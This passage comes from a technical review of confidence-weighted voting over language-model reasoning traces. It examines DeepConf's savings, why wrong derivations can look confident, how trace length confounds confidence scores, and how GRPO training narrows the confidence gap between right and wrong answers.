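A saving of that size can come with only a small gain in accuracy, because additional traces often improve accuracy very little. Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024 is an extreme case. With DeepConf's 90% filter, it scored 87.5% with a budget of 32 traces and 86.4% with 512, so anyone using 512 could have dropped 94% of them without losing accuracy or changing the vote weights. When extra traces make so little difference, even a very small improvement in the vote can look like a large reduction in samples.

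DeepConf reports that, when it filters traces while the model is writing, its 10% setting used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 traces. At that setting, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 7.8 points for DeepSeek-8B on HMMT to a loss of 4.4 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. The 90% setting used 17% to 59% fewer tokens, and accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +1.6 points.

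These savings come partly from abandoning low-confidence traces and partly from stopping sampling once the vote reaches a consensus. Fu and colleagues report enough detail to separate the two in a few cases. The table gives the tokens used, in millions, for all 30 AIME 2024 problems.

| Model and setting | Majority vote, 512 traces | Abandoning traces | Also stopping at consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
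| Qwen3-32B, top 90% | 200 | 194 | 88 |
| Qwen3-32B, top 10% | 200 | 140 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-8B, top 10% | 355 | 151 | 78 |

Stopping at consensus provides about 95% of the saving for Qwen3-32B with the 90% setting and a little over half with the 10% setting. For DeepSeek-8B, abandoning weak traces provides about three-quarters of the saving.

A majority vote can also stop early when the samples agree, without any confidence score. Fu and colleagues cite several earlier methods for reducing the number of samples, but their baseline always uses all 512 traces. An ordinary majority vote could therefore have achieved part of the headline 84.7% reduction for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025. A fairer comparison would use a majority vote that stops at the same level of agreement.

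### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from treating filtering and weighting as one method. DeepConf's large gains come from discarding 90% of the traces, and Althoubi states that the 280 comparisons exclude filtering methods. Those comparisons could hardly have filtered at DeepConf's rate, since they used eight samples and 10% of eight is less than one trace. For weighting alone, the two studies found similarly small average gains, about 0.05 points across DeepConf's 23 combinations and about 0.2 points across Althoubi's comparisons.

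Taking more samples does not necessarily make weighting more useful. In a vote of eight, the two leading answers can be no closer than 4 to 3 without a tie, and the second answer then needs 1.33 times the first's mean confidence to win. Small differences in confidence will therefore do little except break ties. In a vote of 512, they can also overturn a lead of a few votes, but DeepConf's weights still made almost no difference at that size, presumably because few problems were so close.

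CISC reported its savings with only ten responses, so a larger sample can't explain the difference. Its exponential weights can give one trace several times the weight of another. With P(True), the model also judges a finished answer, which may draw on different information from the token probabilities along the way. Althoubi's twelve signals included a similar self-verification score, but the vote used only one signal from each family.

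Reasoning leaves fewer problems for confidence weights to correct, but this does not establish that the weights work for ordinary models, like those in the CISC experiments, and fail for reasoning models. Althoubi compared Qwen3 with thinking on and off. Fewer than half of the samples were correct on 13.6% of problems with thinking on and 36.9% with thinking off, averaged over the benchmarks and both model sizes. Althoubi also found that wrong answers match each other more often when thinking is on, which tends to give a wrong answer a larger lead.

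But four of Althoubi's eight models were not reasoning, and weighting did not significantly help any of those four either. The results may differ from CISC's because of the confidence score, the way scores are converted into weights, or the measure of success. Applying CISC to Qwen3 with thinking on and off could separate the effect of reasoning from these other explanations.

DeepConf and Althoubi's study both used open-weight models, the largest being GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B respectively. Fu and colleagues' opening chart includes GPT-5 and o4-mini, at 94.6% and 92.7% on AIME 2025, but these are single-trace scores from other sources. Comparing them with a vote over 512 traces from GPT-OSS-120B doesn't show how much weighting or filtering would help the larger commercial models.

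Many commercial systems do not provide the token probabilities that DeepConf needs. A user can ask such a system to state its confidence instead, but the stated number may be a poor substitute. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks. They compared each rating with the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer.

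Across individual questions, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.135. It was much higher, at 0.48, between averages for each combination of task, model and prompt, but a vote can't use that agreement. The 0.135 figure also comes from comparing different questions, so it does not directly measure how well stated confidence ranks several answers to the same question.

Zhang and colleagues also found that stated ratings often bunch near the top of the scale. Smaller models without instruction tuning mostly gave 8 or 10. If those two ratings are used directly as vote weights, a minority answer can win only if its traces are the ones rated 10 and the majority has fewer than five votes for every four in the minority.

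## Why can a wrong derivation carry high confidence?

Wrong traces often score nearly as high as right ones, partly because the model computes each token's probability from the problem and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole trace is a product of such conditional probabilities:

P(trace) = P(x₁ | problem) × P(x₂ | problem, x₁) × P(x₃ | problem, x₁, x₂) × …

A false premise may lower the probability of the token that introduces it. The probabilities of later tokens are conditional on that premise, so correct algebra from a false premise can be as predictable as correct algebra from a true one.

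### A misread premise

In an invented problem, a rectangle has a perimeter of 36 and a length 3 more than twice its width, and the task is to find its area. The length and width add up to half the perimeter, 18, so a width of w gives 3w + 3 = 18. The width is 5, the length 13 and the area 65.

Suppose one trace wrongly uses 36 as the sum of the length and the width. Its equation is then 3w + 3 = 36, which gives a width of 11, a length of 25 and an area of 275. Every step after that error is correct.

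The table shows six tokens from each trace, treating each number as one token. The probabilities are invented, and the confidences are computed from the top three candidates.

| What the model is writing | Wrong trace | Correct trace | Top three probabilities | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The constant in "2w + …" | 3 | 3 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.08 |
| Length plus width | 36 | 18 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 1.50 |
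| The value of 3w | 33 | 15 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.08 |
| The width | 11 | 5 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.08 |
| The length | 25 | 13 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.08 |
| The area | 275 | 65 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 2.62 |

Both traces average 2.74. We assume their confidence is equal in the last four rows because each calculation is equally easy given the line before it. Their confidence must be equal in the second row because the traces share the same text up to that point, so the model computes the same distribution for both, and token confidence doesn't depend on which candidate the sampler draws. Confidence dips to 1.50 where the traces diverge, but it dips just as far in the trace that reads the problem correctly.

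Any difference in confidence must therefore come from what follows. If all traces continued as in the table, the wrong answer, 36, would beat the correct answer, 18, by 55 votes to 40. The correct traces would need 1.38 times the confidence of the wrong ones to win, but the two groups have the same confidence.

Kang and colleagues expect an early error to make later steps less certain, and sometimes it probably does. A misreading that led to a width of 10⅔ might make a model less certain and lead it to check its work. The misreading here gives whole numbers, so nothing later looks odd. If this explanation is right, low confidence should flag mistakes more often when they produce odd-looking results.

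*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of this kind of slip. Llama-3.1-8B had to find the sum of the distinct prime factors of 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a second 7 in place of the 3, then correctly added the distinct factors it had written, 2, 7 and 13, and reported 22 instead of 25.

Ko and colleagues looked for the tokens where traces go wrong. They sampled 64 new continuations from each position in a trace to estimate the chance of reaching the correct answer. A "cliff token" is one where this estimate drops by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B had given a probability above 99% to 47.9% of the 96 cliff tokens.

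These drops must be almost entirely noise, so they are little evidence that models go wrong while certain. If a token has a probability of 99%, then 99% of the continuations sampled just before it will begin with that token. Writing the token can therefore lower the true chance of success by at most one percentage point, whereas a cliff requires a fall of at least 18 points. With a test at nearly every token of 230 traces, some falls of that size will occur by chance.

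Likewise, if the model had given 36 a probability of 0.99 in the rectangle example, writing it would barely have changed the chance of success, because almost every trace would have made the same mistake. There would have been no dip to find and hardly any correct traces to weight.

Low confidence does mark risky places in a trace. Tokens that were not the model's first choice made up 17.7% of Qwen3-8B's cliff tokens but only 3.1% of all its tokens. But a useful vote weight has to separate the traces that got past those places safely from the ones that didn't, and low confidence at a risky place doesn't do that.

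### A short doubt in a long trace

Even when a wrong trace does contain an extra moment of doubt, averaging can hide it. Suppose that a trace of 2,000 tokens has 20 tokens with a confidence of 4 and 1,980 with a confidence of 16. Its average is

(20 × 4 + 1,980 × 16) / 2,000 = 15.88

A trace with no doubtful tokens would have an average confidence of 16, only 0.8% higher than the trace with 20 doubtful tokens. In a trace of 20,000 tokens, the same 20 would lower the average only to 15.99. To overturn a vote of 36 to 28 for a wrong answer, the correct traces would need an average confidence about 29% higher than that of the wrong ones.

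DeepConf's lowest-window score is meant to address this problem, but a 2,048-token window still averages over many tokens. If it contains the same 20 doubtful tokens, it also scores 15.88, while a 256-token window would score 15.06. The long window can detect low confidence that lasts for a thousand tokens, but it can barely detect a drop confined to a single sentence.

Token confidence drops only briefly at words that signal hesitation, such as "Wait". Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, recorded it in 8,000 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. On MATH-500 problems, confidence at these words fell to about 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's mean, then recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces, although incorrect traces contained slightly more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens, compared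 with 5.8 in correct ones).

Shortening the window helped on only one of Mallappa's two benchmarks. On MATH-500, the best of 28 combinations of filter and length raised the within-question AUROC from 0.585 to 0.684. On GSM8K, no combination beat the original 2,048-token window, which had an AUROC of 0.625.

### Commitment before the answer

Measuring only the probability of the final answer doesn't solve the problem, because the preceding reasoning has usually determined that answer. After "the length is 25 and the width is 11, so the area is", the number 275 is nearly certain. Its probability reflects how strongly the preceding text implies it, and a correct trace implies the correct answer, 65, just as strongly.

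Althoubi found signs of this in the formula that combined six signals to predict whether an answer is correct. The table gives the formula's coefficient for the answer's log-probability. A positive coefficient means that the formula rates a more probable answer as more likely to be correct when the other five signals are held fixed.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.129 | −0.176 |
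| Qwen3-32B | −0.080 | −0.379 |

Turning on thinking lowered the coefficient by about 0.30 in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. In Qwen3-8B, this changed the sign from positive to negative. In Qwen3-32B, the coefficient was already negative without thinking, so Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller model. The coefficient was also negative in both Olmo reasoning models, but it was positive in both Gemma models.

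In the abstract, Althoubi makes a stronger claim, that answer log-probability predicts error when reasoning is on. A coefficient in a joint formula can't establish this, because the formula also includes agreement among the samples, which overlaps with answer probability. An input that is useful alone can get a negative coefficient when a better, related input is included. A direct test would measure the AUROC of answer log-probability alone, among traces for the same problem.

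Althoubi's explanation is that reasoning commits the model to an answer before it writes one. Bahuguna (2026), whom Althoubi quotes, similarly calls the answer token "a near-deterministic readout of a chain that has already committed". Neither remark establishes why a firmer commitment should suggest a wrong answer. One possibility is that a model that has considered alternatives and found its mistake ends up slightly less certain of its answer than one that never reconsidered.

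Entropy at the answer token is unreliable too. Within a single model, its AUROC ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 depending on the benchmark, so weighting votes by this entropy could help on some sets of problems and hurt on others.

Althoubi also cites two studies of how reasoning affects confidence. Tairan Fu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind DeepConf, found that step-by-step reasoning raises confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones. Mei and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models become more overconfident as they reason more deeply. Althoubi's summary doesn't distinguish the confidence a model states in words from the probability it assigns to its tokens, and the two can differ widely.

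Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, which need not harm a vote. But if reasoning raises confidence more in wrong answers than in right ones, it narrows the confidence gap between them that weighting depends on.

### Whether wrong traces look certain or hesitant

The rectangle example shows that a wrong trace can have confidence as high as a right one. The evidence is mixed on whether this is true of most wrong traces.

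In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) distinguish committed failures, in which the model settles on a wrong path early, from failures of persistent uncertainty, in which it remains unsure throughout. To tell them apart, they computed ten measures of token uncertainty over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each trace and over the whole trace, and tested which stretch best predicted a wrong answer. If an early stretch predicted better than the whole trace, they classed the model's failures on that benchmark as committed.

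Of the 23 combinations of model and dataset, 14 were committed and nine persistent. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so this is one of the few results that extend beyond open-weight models. But the difference was small. In the committed group, the early stretch improved the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of how well a classifier finds failures, by an average of 0.013.

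Even that figure is probably too high. Thoria and colleagues chose the best of up to six early stretches, and called a combination committed only if that stretch beat the whole trace. All 14 committed combinations therefore favour the early stretch by definition, so the sign test they report for this group is not evidence of an effect. They also inferred commitment from where prediction works best, and did not test whether confidence was high after that point.

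Their result seems to conflict with DeepConf, where confidence in the first tenth of a trace was only weakly related to correctness. The conflict may arise because Thoria and colleagues used one trace per question, so their classifier could succeed by recognising hard questions. Uncertainty in the opening lines may be a good sign that a question is hard, but all traces for the same question will tend to share that uncertainty.

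Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *THINKROUTER* that wrong traces were usually more confident than right ones. They studied latent reasoning, in which the model feeds itself a blend of the likely tokens at each step, weighted by their probabilities, instead of committing to one. They counted the steps at which the top candidate's probability fell below a threshold, for Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on science questions and coding problems. In most cases, traces that ended in a wrong answer had fewer such steps than those that ended in a right one.

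Xu and colleagues hypothesize that blending incompatible candidates adds noise, which builds up until the model becomes confident in a poorly supported direction. Ordinary traces don't involve this blending. Their remedy, sampling a single token whenever the top probability is low, raised average accuracy by 5.6 to 13.8 points over purely latent reasoning in four models. However, switching between the two modes at random also beat purely latent reasoning in most cases, so using confidence to decide when to switch doesn't fully explain the gain.

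In ordinary traces, wrong derivations mostly carry lower confidence than correct ones. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) measured uncertainty at every token in five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K and a set of logic puzzles. Incorrect traces were more uncertain on most measures, at the beginning, middle and end.

In one traced mistake, Qwen3-0.6B was asked how much more likely one event was than another, given probabilities of 50% and 25%. The expected answer was the difference, 25%. The model's reasoning mentioned both the difference and the ratio, but it used the ratio and answered 200%. At the sentence where it selected the ratio, the uncertainty signal rose to about 2.4 times its average over the surrounding 200 tokens.

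So a misreading can produce a visible peak in the signal. But when the model correctly answered a variant of the same question, the signal also peaked where it settled on an interpretation, in that case the difference, as we would expect from the second row of the rectangle table. The incorrect trace also had several other peaks, the largest at the opening and at the "Final Answer" heading. Someone who didn't already know where the mistake was could not have found it from the curve.

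One of the measures used by Grünefeld and colleagues estimates how well the training data support the answer that the model will eventually give. Wrong answers scored as better supported than right ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. The researchers suggest that a model may take poorly supported steps towards a familiar answer. If so, a model can be uncertain during a derivation and still be confident in its final answer.

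Incorrect traces also show more hesitation in their wording. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) looked at the token after each paragraph break in traces from two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. In QwQ-32B, the average probability of "Alternatively" at those points was 17.8% in incorrect traces and 7.8% in correct ones. In a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figures for "Wait" were 25.8% and 15.4%.

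These averages cover different questions, so hard questions could account for both the hesitation and the errors. The results from Grünefeld and colleagues have the same problem, because they used one trace per question. Mallappa's count of hesitation words is better evidence about voting, because it covers only problems with both correct and incorrect traces. The difference there was much smaller. It seems that wrong traces are usually somewhat less confident than right ones, which is consistent with weighting giving the right answer slightly more than half the time when it changes the outcome of a vote.

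### Whether the score mostly measures length

Wrong traces also tend to be longer. A score that falls as a trace grows will therefore rank correct traces higher, even if it contains no other information about mistakes. Mallappa tested whether this effect explains the success of DeepConf's lowest-window score.

The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned to reason by imitating traces from DeepSeek-R1. It wrote 16 traces for each of 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. The AUROCs below are averages over problems with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, and exclude traces that reached the 8,192-token limit. The last row gives 95% intervals in brackets.

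| | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with mixed answers | 31 | 96 |
| Lowest-window confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length, shortest ranked highest | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window confidence, length removed | 0.486 (0.372 to 0.607) | 0.520 (0.463 to 0.575) |

Length did clearly better than confidence on MATH-500 and about as well on GSM8K. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa compared each trace with others for the same problem, fitted a line predicting confidence from the logarithm of length, and kept only the part of confidence that the line did not explain. That part did no better than chance on either benchmark. Mean confidence over the whole trace gave the same result.

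A trace's minimum window confidence tends to fall as the trace gets longer, because more windows give more chances for a low value. Suppose that each window's confidence is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected minimum is 16 for a trace with one window, 15.0 for four windows and 14.6 for eight. A filter based on this minimum would favour shorter traces, even though every window's confidence comes from the same distribution.

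The minimum keeps falling even when confidence is averaged over 2,048 tokens, because confidence drifts slowly. Easy and difficult stretches can last for hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a long average smooths out the rapid changes but leaves the drift. If token confidences were independent, the average would vary about 45 times less than a single token does, and the minimum would hardly move.

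Mallappa checked this within single traces, where neither the problem nor the final answer changes. On MATH-500, the lowest-window score fell by an average of 0.74 as the portion examined grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When the tokens were randomly shuffled, which destroys the drift, it fell by only 0.15. Mallappa then built artificial signals that fluctuate as strongly as the real ones at every frequency, but with random timing. Their minimum fell by 1.10, so drift alone can explain the decline in real traces.

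The length-removed test can hide a real link between confidence and mistakes. If doubt makes a model both less confident and more long-winded, removing the effect of length also removes information about doubt. The test shows only that confidence adds no detectable information about mistakes beyond what length provides. This limit hardly matters for a vote, which could use length instead, because counting tokens doesn't require access to their probabilities.

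Incorrect traces fluctuated slightly more from one token to the next. A score based on this fluctuation still had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks after Mallappa removed the effect of length, but combining it with length did no better than length alone.

None of the scores reliably improved the vote, either. When Mallappa kept between 6% and 75% of the traces, accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 87.7% to 93.3%, compared with 91.0% for a majority vote over all of them. On MATH-500, majority voting reached 92.0% and only 92.5% of the problems had a correct trace, so no filter could have gained more than half a percentage point. Simulated early stopping did no better. With half the compute, the best confidence rule scored 88.4% on MATH-500, compared with 90.0% for sampling fewer traces.

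This audit covers one small model and fairly easy problems. Many of the traces, including 75% of those on GSM8K, were shorter than a single window, so their lowest-window score is the same as their average. DeepConf's largest gain came from an 8-billion-parameter model on much harder problems with much longer traces. Longer traces have more windows, which can lower the minimum by chance, but they may also contain more real breakdowns. Ranking DeepSeek-8B's HMMT traces by length would show how much of its 14.3-point gain a token count could match.

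Other measures may have the same weakness. Five of the ten measures that Thoria and colleagues used are maxima of uncertainty, which rise with length just as minima of confidence fall. They removed any text after the final answer, but that doesn't correct for the length of the reasoning before it. Longer traces also contain more hedging words, and Althoubi found that removing the effect of length lowered the AUROC of a hedging-word count from 0.807 to 0.474 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

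Researchers disagree about what causes the link between length and correctness. Devic and colleagues (2026) compared models on ten knowledge and multiple-choice benchmarks before and after reasoning training. They found that the AUROC of length was 0.56 to 0.60 for the base models and 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models, and concluded that reasoning training had changed the relationship.

Althoubi disputes this conclusion. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in the four reasoning models and 0.878 in the four others. The highest value, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which Althoubi says has had no reasoning training. Althoubi argues that the form of the answer matters instead. Length's AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where solutions vary greatly in length, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

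The Gemma result is good evidence that length can be informative without reasoning training. The comparison of averages is weaker evidence, because two of the four "non-reasoning" models are Qwen3 with thinking turned off, which went through the same reasoning training. Devic and colleagues could still be right that reasoning training strengthens the link on the kinds of questions they used.

Althoubi's figures for length are also much higher than Mallappa's, probably because Althoubi compared traces across all the problems in a benchmark. Mallappa compared traces for the same problem, as a vote does, and the highest figure was 0.715.

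## What does training on verifiable rewards do to a model's confidence?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) seems to raise a model's confidence in both right and wrong answers and to narrow the confidence gap between them. Weighted voting depends on that gap. In one experiment, filtering votes helped before training but not after.

### How GRPO updates a model

Most of this evidence comes from one RLVR algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each training problem, GRPO works as follows:

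1. Sample a group of traces from the current model.
2. Give each trace a reward of 1 if an automatic check finds its final answer correct, and 0 if not.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the trace's advantage.
4. Assign that advantage to every token in the trace.
5. Change the model's parameters so that tokens with positive advantages become more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable.

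If four of the 16 traces in a group are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct trace has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With 12 correct traces, the advantages are +0.58 for correct traces and −1.73 for wrong ones. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Every token in a trace gets the same advantage. A lucky guess in a correct trace gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem, and correct algebra in a wrong trace gets the same −0.58 as the misreading that caused the wrong answer.

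### Why the reward favours certainty

A reward for the final answer gives no credit for justified doubt. Suppose that the wording of some problems allows two readings, A and B, and the model can't tell which one the setter intended. Reading A is right in 60% of these problems. If the model chooses A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

Suppose A is the right answer to 60% of problems and B to the other 40%, and a model that can't tell which are which chooses A with probability p. Its average reward is 0.52 if p = 0.6 and 0.60 if it always chooses A, so training pushes p towards 1. On the problems where B is right, nearly every trace then makes the same mistake with high confidence, and few correct traces are left to vote for B.

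Unlike training on verifiable rewards, imitation training teaches a model to match how often each answer appears in its example texts. If 60% of them choose A, the model's loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.6. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that accuracy and calibration pull an RLVR model's parameters in conflicting directions.

GRPO's normalisation can add a further bias when the outcome depends on chance. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes, using synthetic data and biological experiments. GRPO produced overconfident predictions, while two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated ones. Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO made its predictions well calibrated too.

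A hypothetical example shows how that division can cause overconfidence. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, half of a group's traces predict 80% and half predict 90%, and the reward is minus the squared error. If the event happens, the 90% predictions score 0.03 higher. If it doesn't, the 80% predictions score 0.17 higher. On average, the 80% predictions score 0.01 higher. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so the 90% predictions score higher on average because the event usually happens.

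This finding doesn't apply directly to math problems with one fixed answer. When the reward only marks traces right or wrong, the division rescales all the advantages for a problem by the same factor. Removing the division would change how much each problem counts in training, but training would still not reward doubt.

### Why the distribution narrows

Entropy is the usual measure of how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. It often falls steeply during RLVR, an effect known as entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. The model samples its likely tokens most often, so when those tokens appear in successful traces, training makes them even more likely.

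Sampling a token frequently isn't enough by itself to narrow the distribution, as their equations imply. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and every choice at that position has the same advantage, A. In nine draws out of ten, the model samples that token, and the update raises its score by an amount proportional to 0.1A. In the tenth, the model samples something else, and the update lowers the token's score by an amount proportional to 0.9A. The two effects cancel on average. The distribution narrows systematically only if the likelier tokens also tend to have higher advantages.

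Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this condition as a covariance. For a small update at one position,

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), π(a) × A(a))

Here π(a) is the probability of token a, A(a) is its advantage, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. The covariance is over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution. Entropy falls when the covariance is positive, meaning that likely tokens tend to have higher advantages, and rises when it is negative, meaning that unlikely tokens do.

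Training can first even out and later narrow the distribution at the same position. In the rectangle example, the model gave a probability of 0.55 to 36, the misreading, and 0.40 to 18, the correct value. Rewarding 18 makes the covariance negative, so training at first evens out the distribution. Once 18 becomes the more probable token, the same rewards narrow the distribution.

Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. Their experiments covered eleven open models from four families. According to a summary of *The Entropy Mechanism*, entropy had dropped by 73% after the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, by which point the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. They fitted the relation between performance, R, and entropy, H, with

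R = −a × e^H + b

On this curve, a model's performance rises as its entropy falls, reaching a maximum of b − a at zero entropy. The curve describes training runs without any intervention to maintain entropy, and it may not apply to other runs.

Later tests of the covariance formula seem to disagree. Cui and colleagues report a close match between the covariance and the measured change in entropy, but Jin and colleagues found only weak correlations. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, excluded failed training runs and found that a covariance formula predicted the direction of the change in entropy in 95.5% of the intervals between checkpoints.

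The difference probably comes from what each team put into the formula. Yu and colleagues used the measured change in each token's score. Jin and colleagues used advantages, which they acknowledge predict those changes only under a simpler optimiser than the one they trained with. The high success rate is therefore stronger evidence for the mathematics than for advantages as the cause.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

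Jin and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on the problems in DAPO-Math-17K. They compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses before and after training. Before training, the average was generally higher for correct responses. Training raised both averages and narrowed the gap between them.

They then varied the training objective by adding a multiple of the model's entropy to it, trying multiples of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. On top of the reward for correct answers, a positive multiple rewards the model for uncertainty and a negative one rewards it for certainty. At lower multiples, entropy fell further, the probabilities of both kinds of response rose higher, and the gap between them became smaller.

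GRPO also raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and narrowed the gap between them, though correct responses kept the higher average. Training only on tokens from the better traces, those with non-negative advantages, narrowed the gap further. Training only on tokens with non-positive advantages left a wider gap than ordinary GRPO but still raised the probabilities of both kinds of response.

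Wrong responses become more confident even though GRPO penalises them, probably because right and wrong traces consist mostly of the same operations. Training that makes a model more confident in its algebra on problems it solves also makes it more confident in the algebra it does after misreading a problem.

Jin and colleagues call the narrower gap miscalibration, but it is closer to a loss of discrimination. They also compare responses to different questions, so some of the original gap may have reflected how hard the problems were.

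### What speeds up or slows the collapse

Clipping, the number of updates per batch and the variety of the training problems all affect how far entropy falls, according to Jin and colleagues.

Clipping limits how far an update can move a token's probability. By default, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability reaches 1.2 times its value at sampling, and stops penalising one at 0.8 times that value. The upper limit mostly restrains rare tokens. A token that starts at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, but one that starts at 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 lets the probability of rare but useful tokens rise further, and kept entropy from collapsing. Reducing the lower limit to 0.72 let the probability of unlikely tokens in wrong traces fall further, and made the collapse slightly worse.

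GRPO can also update the model several times on one batch of traces. Updates after the first are called off-policy because an earlier version of the model produced the traces. More off-policy updates made entropy fall faster under the default clipping and rise faster with the higher upper limit, so they seem to amplify whichever change is already happening.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is oracle accuracy with 64 responses per problem.

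| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| GRPO, 2 updates | 0.023 | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO, 4 updates | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 4 updates, higher upper limit | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 4 updates, non-negative advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| 4 updates, non-positive advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |
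| 4 updates, entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |

Increasing the number of updates from one to four cut entropy by 85% and raised average accuracy by less than a point, but oracle accuracy fell by three points. Anyone who samples many traces and selects among them therefore loses some problems they could have solved.

Less varied training data also lowered entropy. A model trained on 616 problems from a few clusters of similar problems ended with an entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.118 for the full set. Its average accuracy was still slightly higher, at 45.1%. A model trained on 616 randomly chosen problems had an entropy of 0.029 and an accuracy of 41.2%.

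### Keeping entropy up

The last row of the table comes from adaptive entropy regularisation, which adds the entropy bonus only when entropy drops below a threshold. Jin and colleagues set the threshold at the model's entropy before training, 0.37. Accuracy rose as much as in ordinary GRPO, so performance can improve without a fall in entropy. But with a threshold of 0.2, average accuracy was 43.1%, about two points lower than without the bonus.

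These runs are promising for voting, but they don't fully show that a model can keep both its accuracy and its informative confidence. Jin and colleagues report response probabilities for the runs with a fixed entropy bonus and benchmark accuracy for the runs with an adaptive one. The fixed bonus reduced overconfidence but didn't eliminate it.

Another repair, from Cui and colleagues, restrains updates only on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, the training library they used, lists average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Jin and colleagues tried two versions of the method on their own 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy was 45.0% and 43.5%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO, though oracle accuracy was three to five points higher than GRPO's.

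*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proposes a method that, in correct traces (positive advantages), gives more weight to tokens the model was unsure about and, in wrong traces (negative advantages), to tokens it was sure about. Confident mistakes therefore get a larger penalty than hesitant ones, unlike in ordinary GRPO. The method still penalizes every confident token in a failed trace, including correct algebra, and it is designed to improve exploration during training, not vote weights.

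### What a narrower gap does to a vote

If a vote weights each trace by the exponential of its average log-probability per token, the ratio between two weights is the exponential of the difference between their averages. Suppose that before training, correct traces average −0.10 and wrong ones −0.30. Their weights are 0.90 and 0.74, a ratio of 1.22. If training moves the averages to −0.02 and −0.06, the weights become 0.98 and 0.94, and the ratio falls to 1.04. For 28 correct traces to outvote 36 wrong ones, the ratio would have to be above about 1.29.

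The gap in this example shrinks partly because log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so both groups must get closer together as they approach it, even if their order stays the same. Token confidence has no upper limit. If the top three probabilities change from 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 to 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001, the log-probability of the leading token rises by only 0.02, but token confidence rises from 3.08 to 4.61.

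So the results from Jin and colleagues don't establish that RLVR narrows the gap in token confidence. They are consistent with DeepConf's weights having almost no effect in reasoning models, but that could also happen because confidence is high across all the traces. The results also don't establish that filtering gets worse, since pushing all the scores towards zero can leave the order of the traces unchanged.

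### Filtering before and after training

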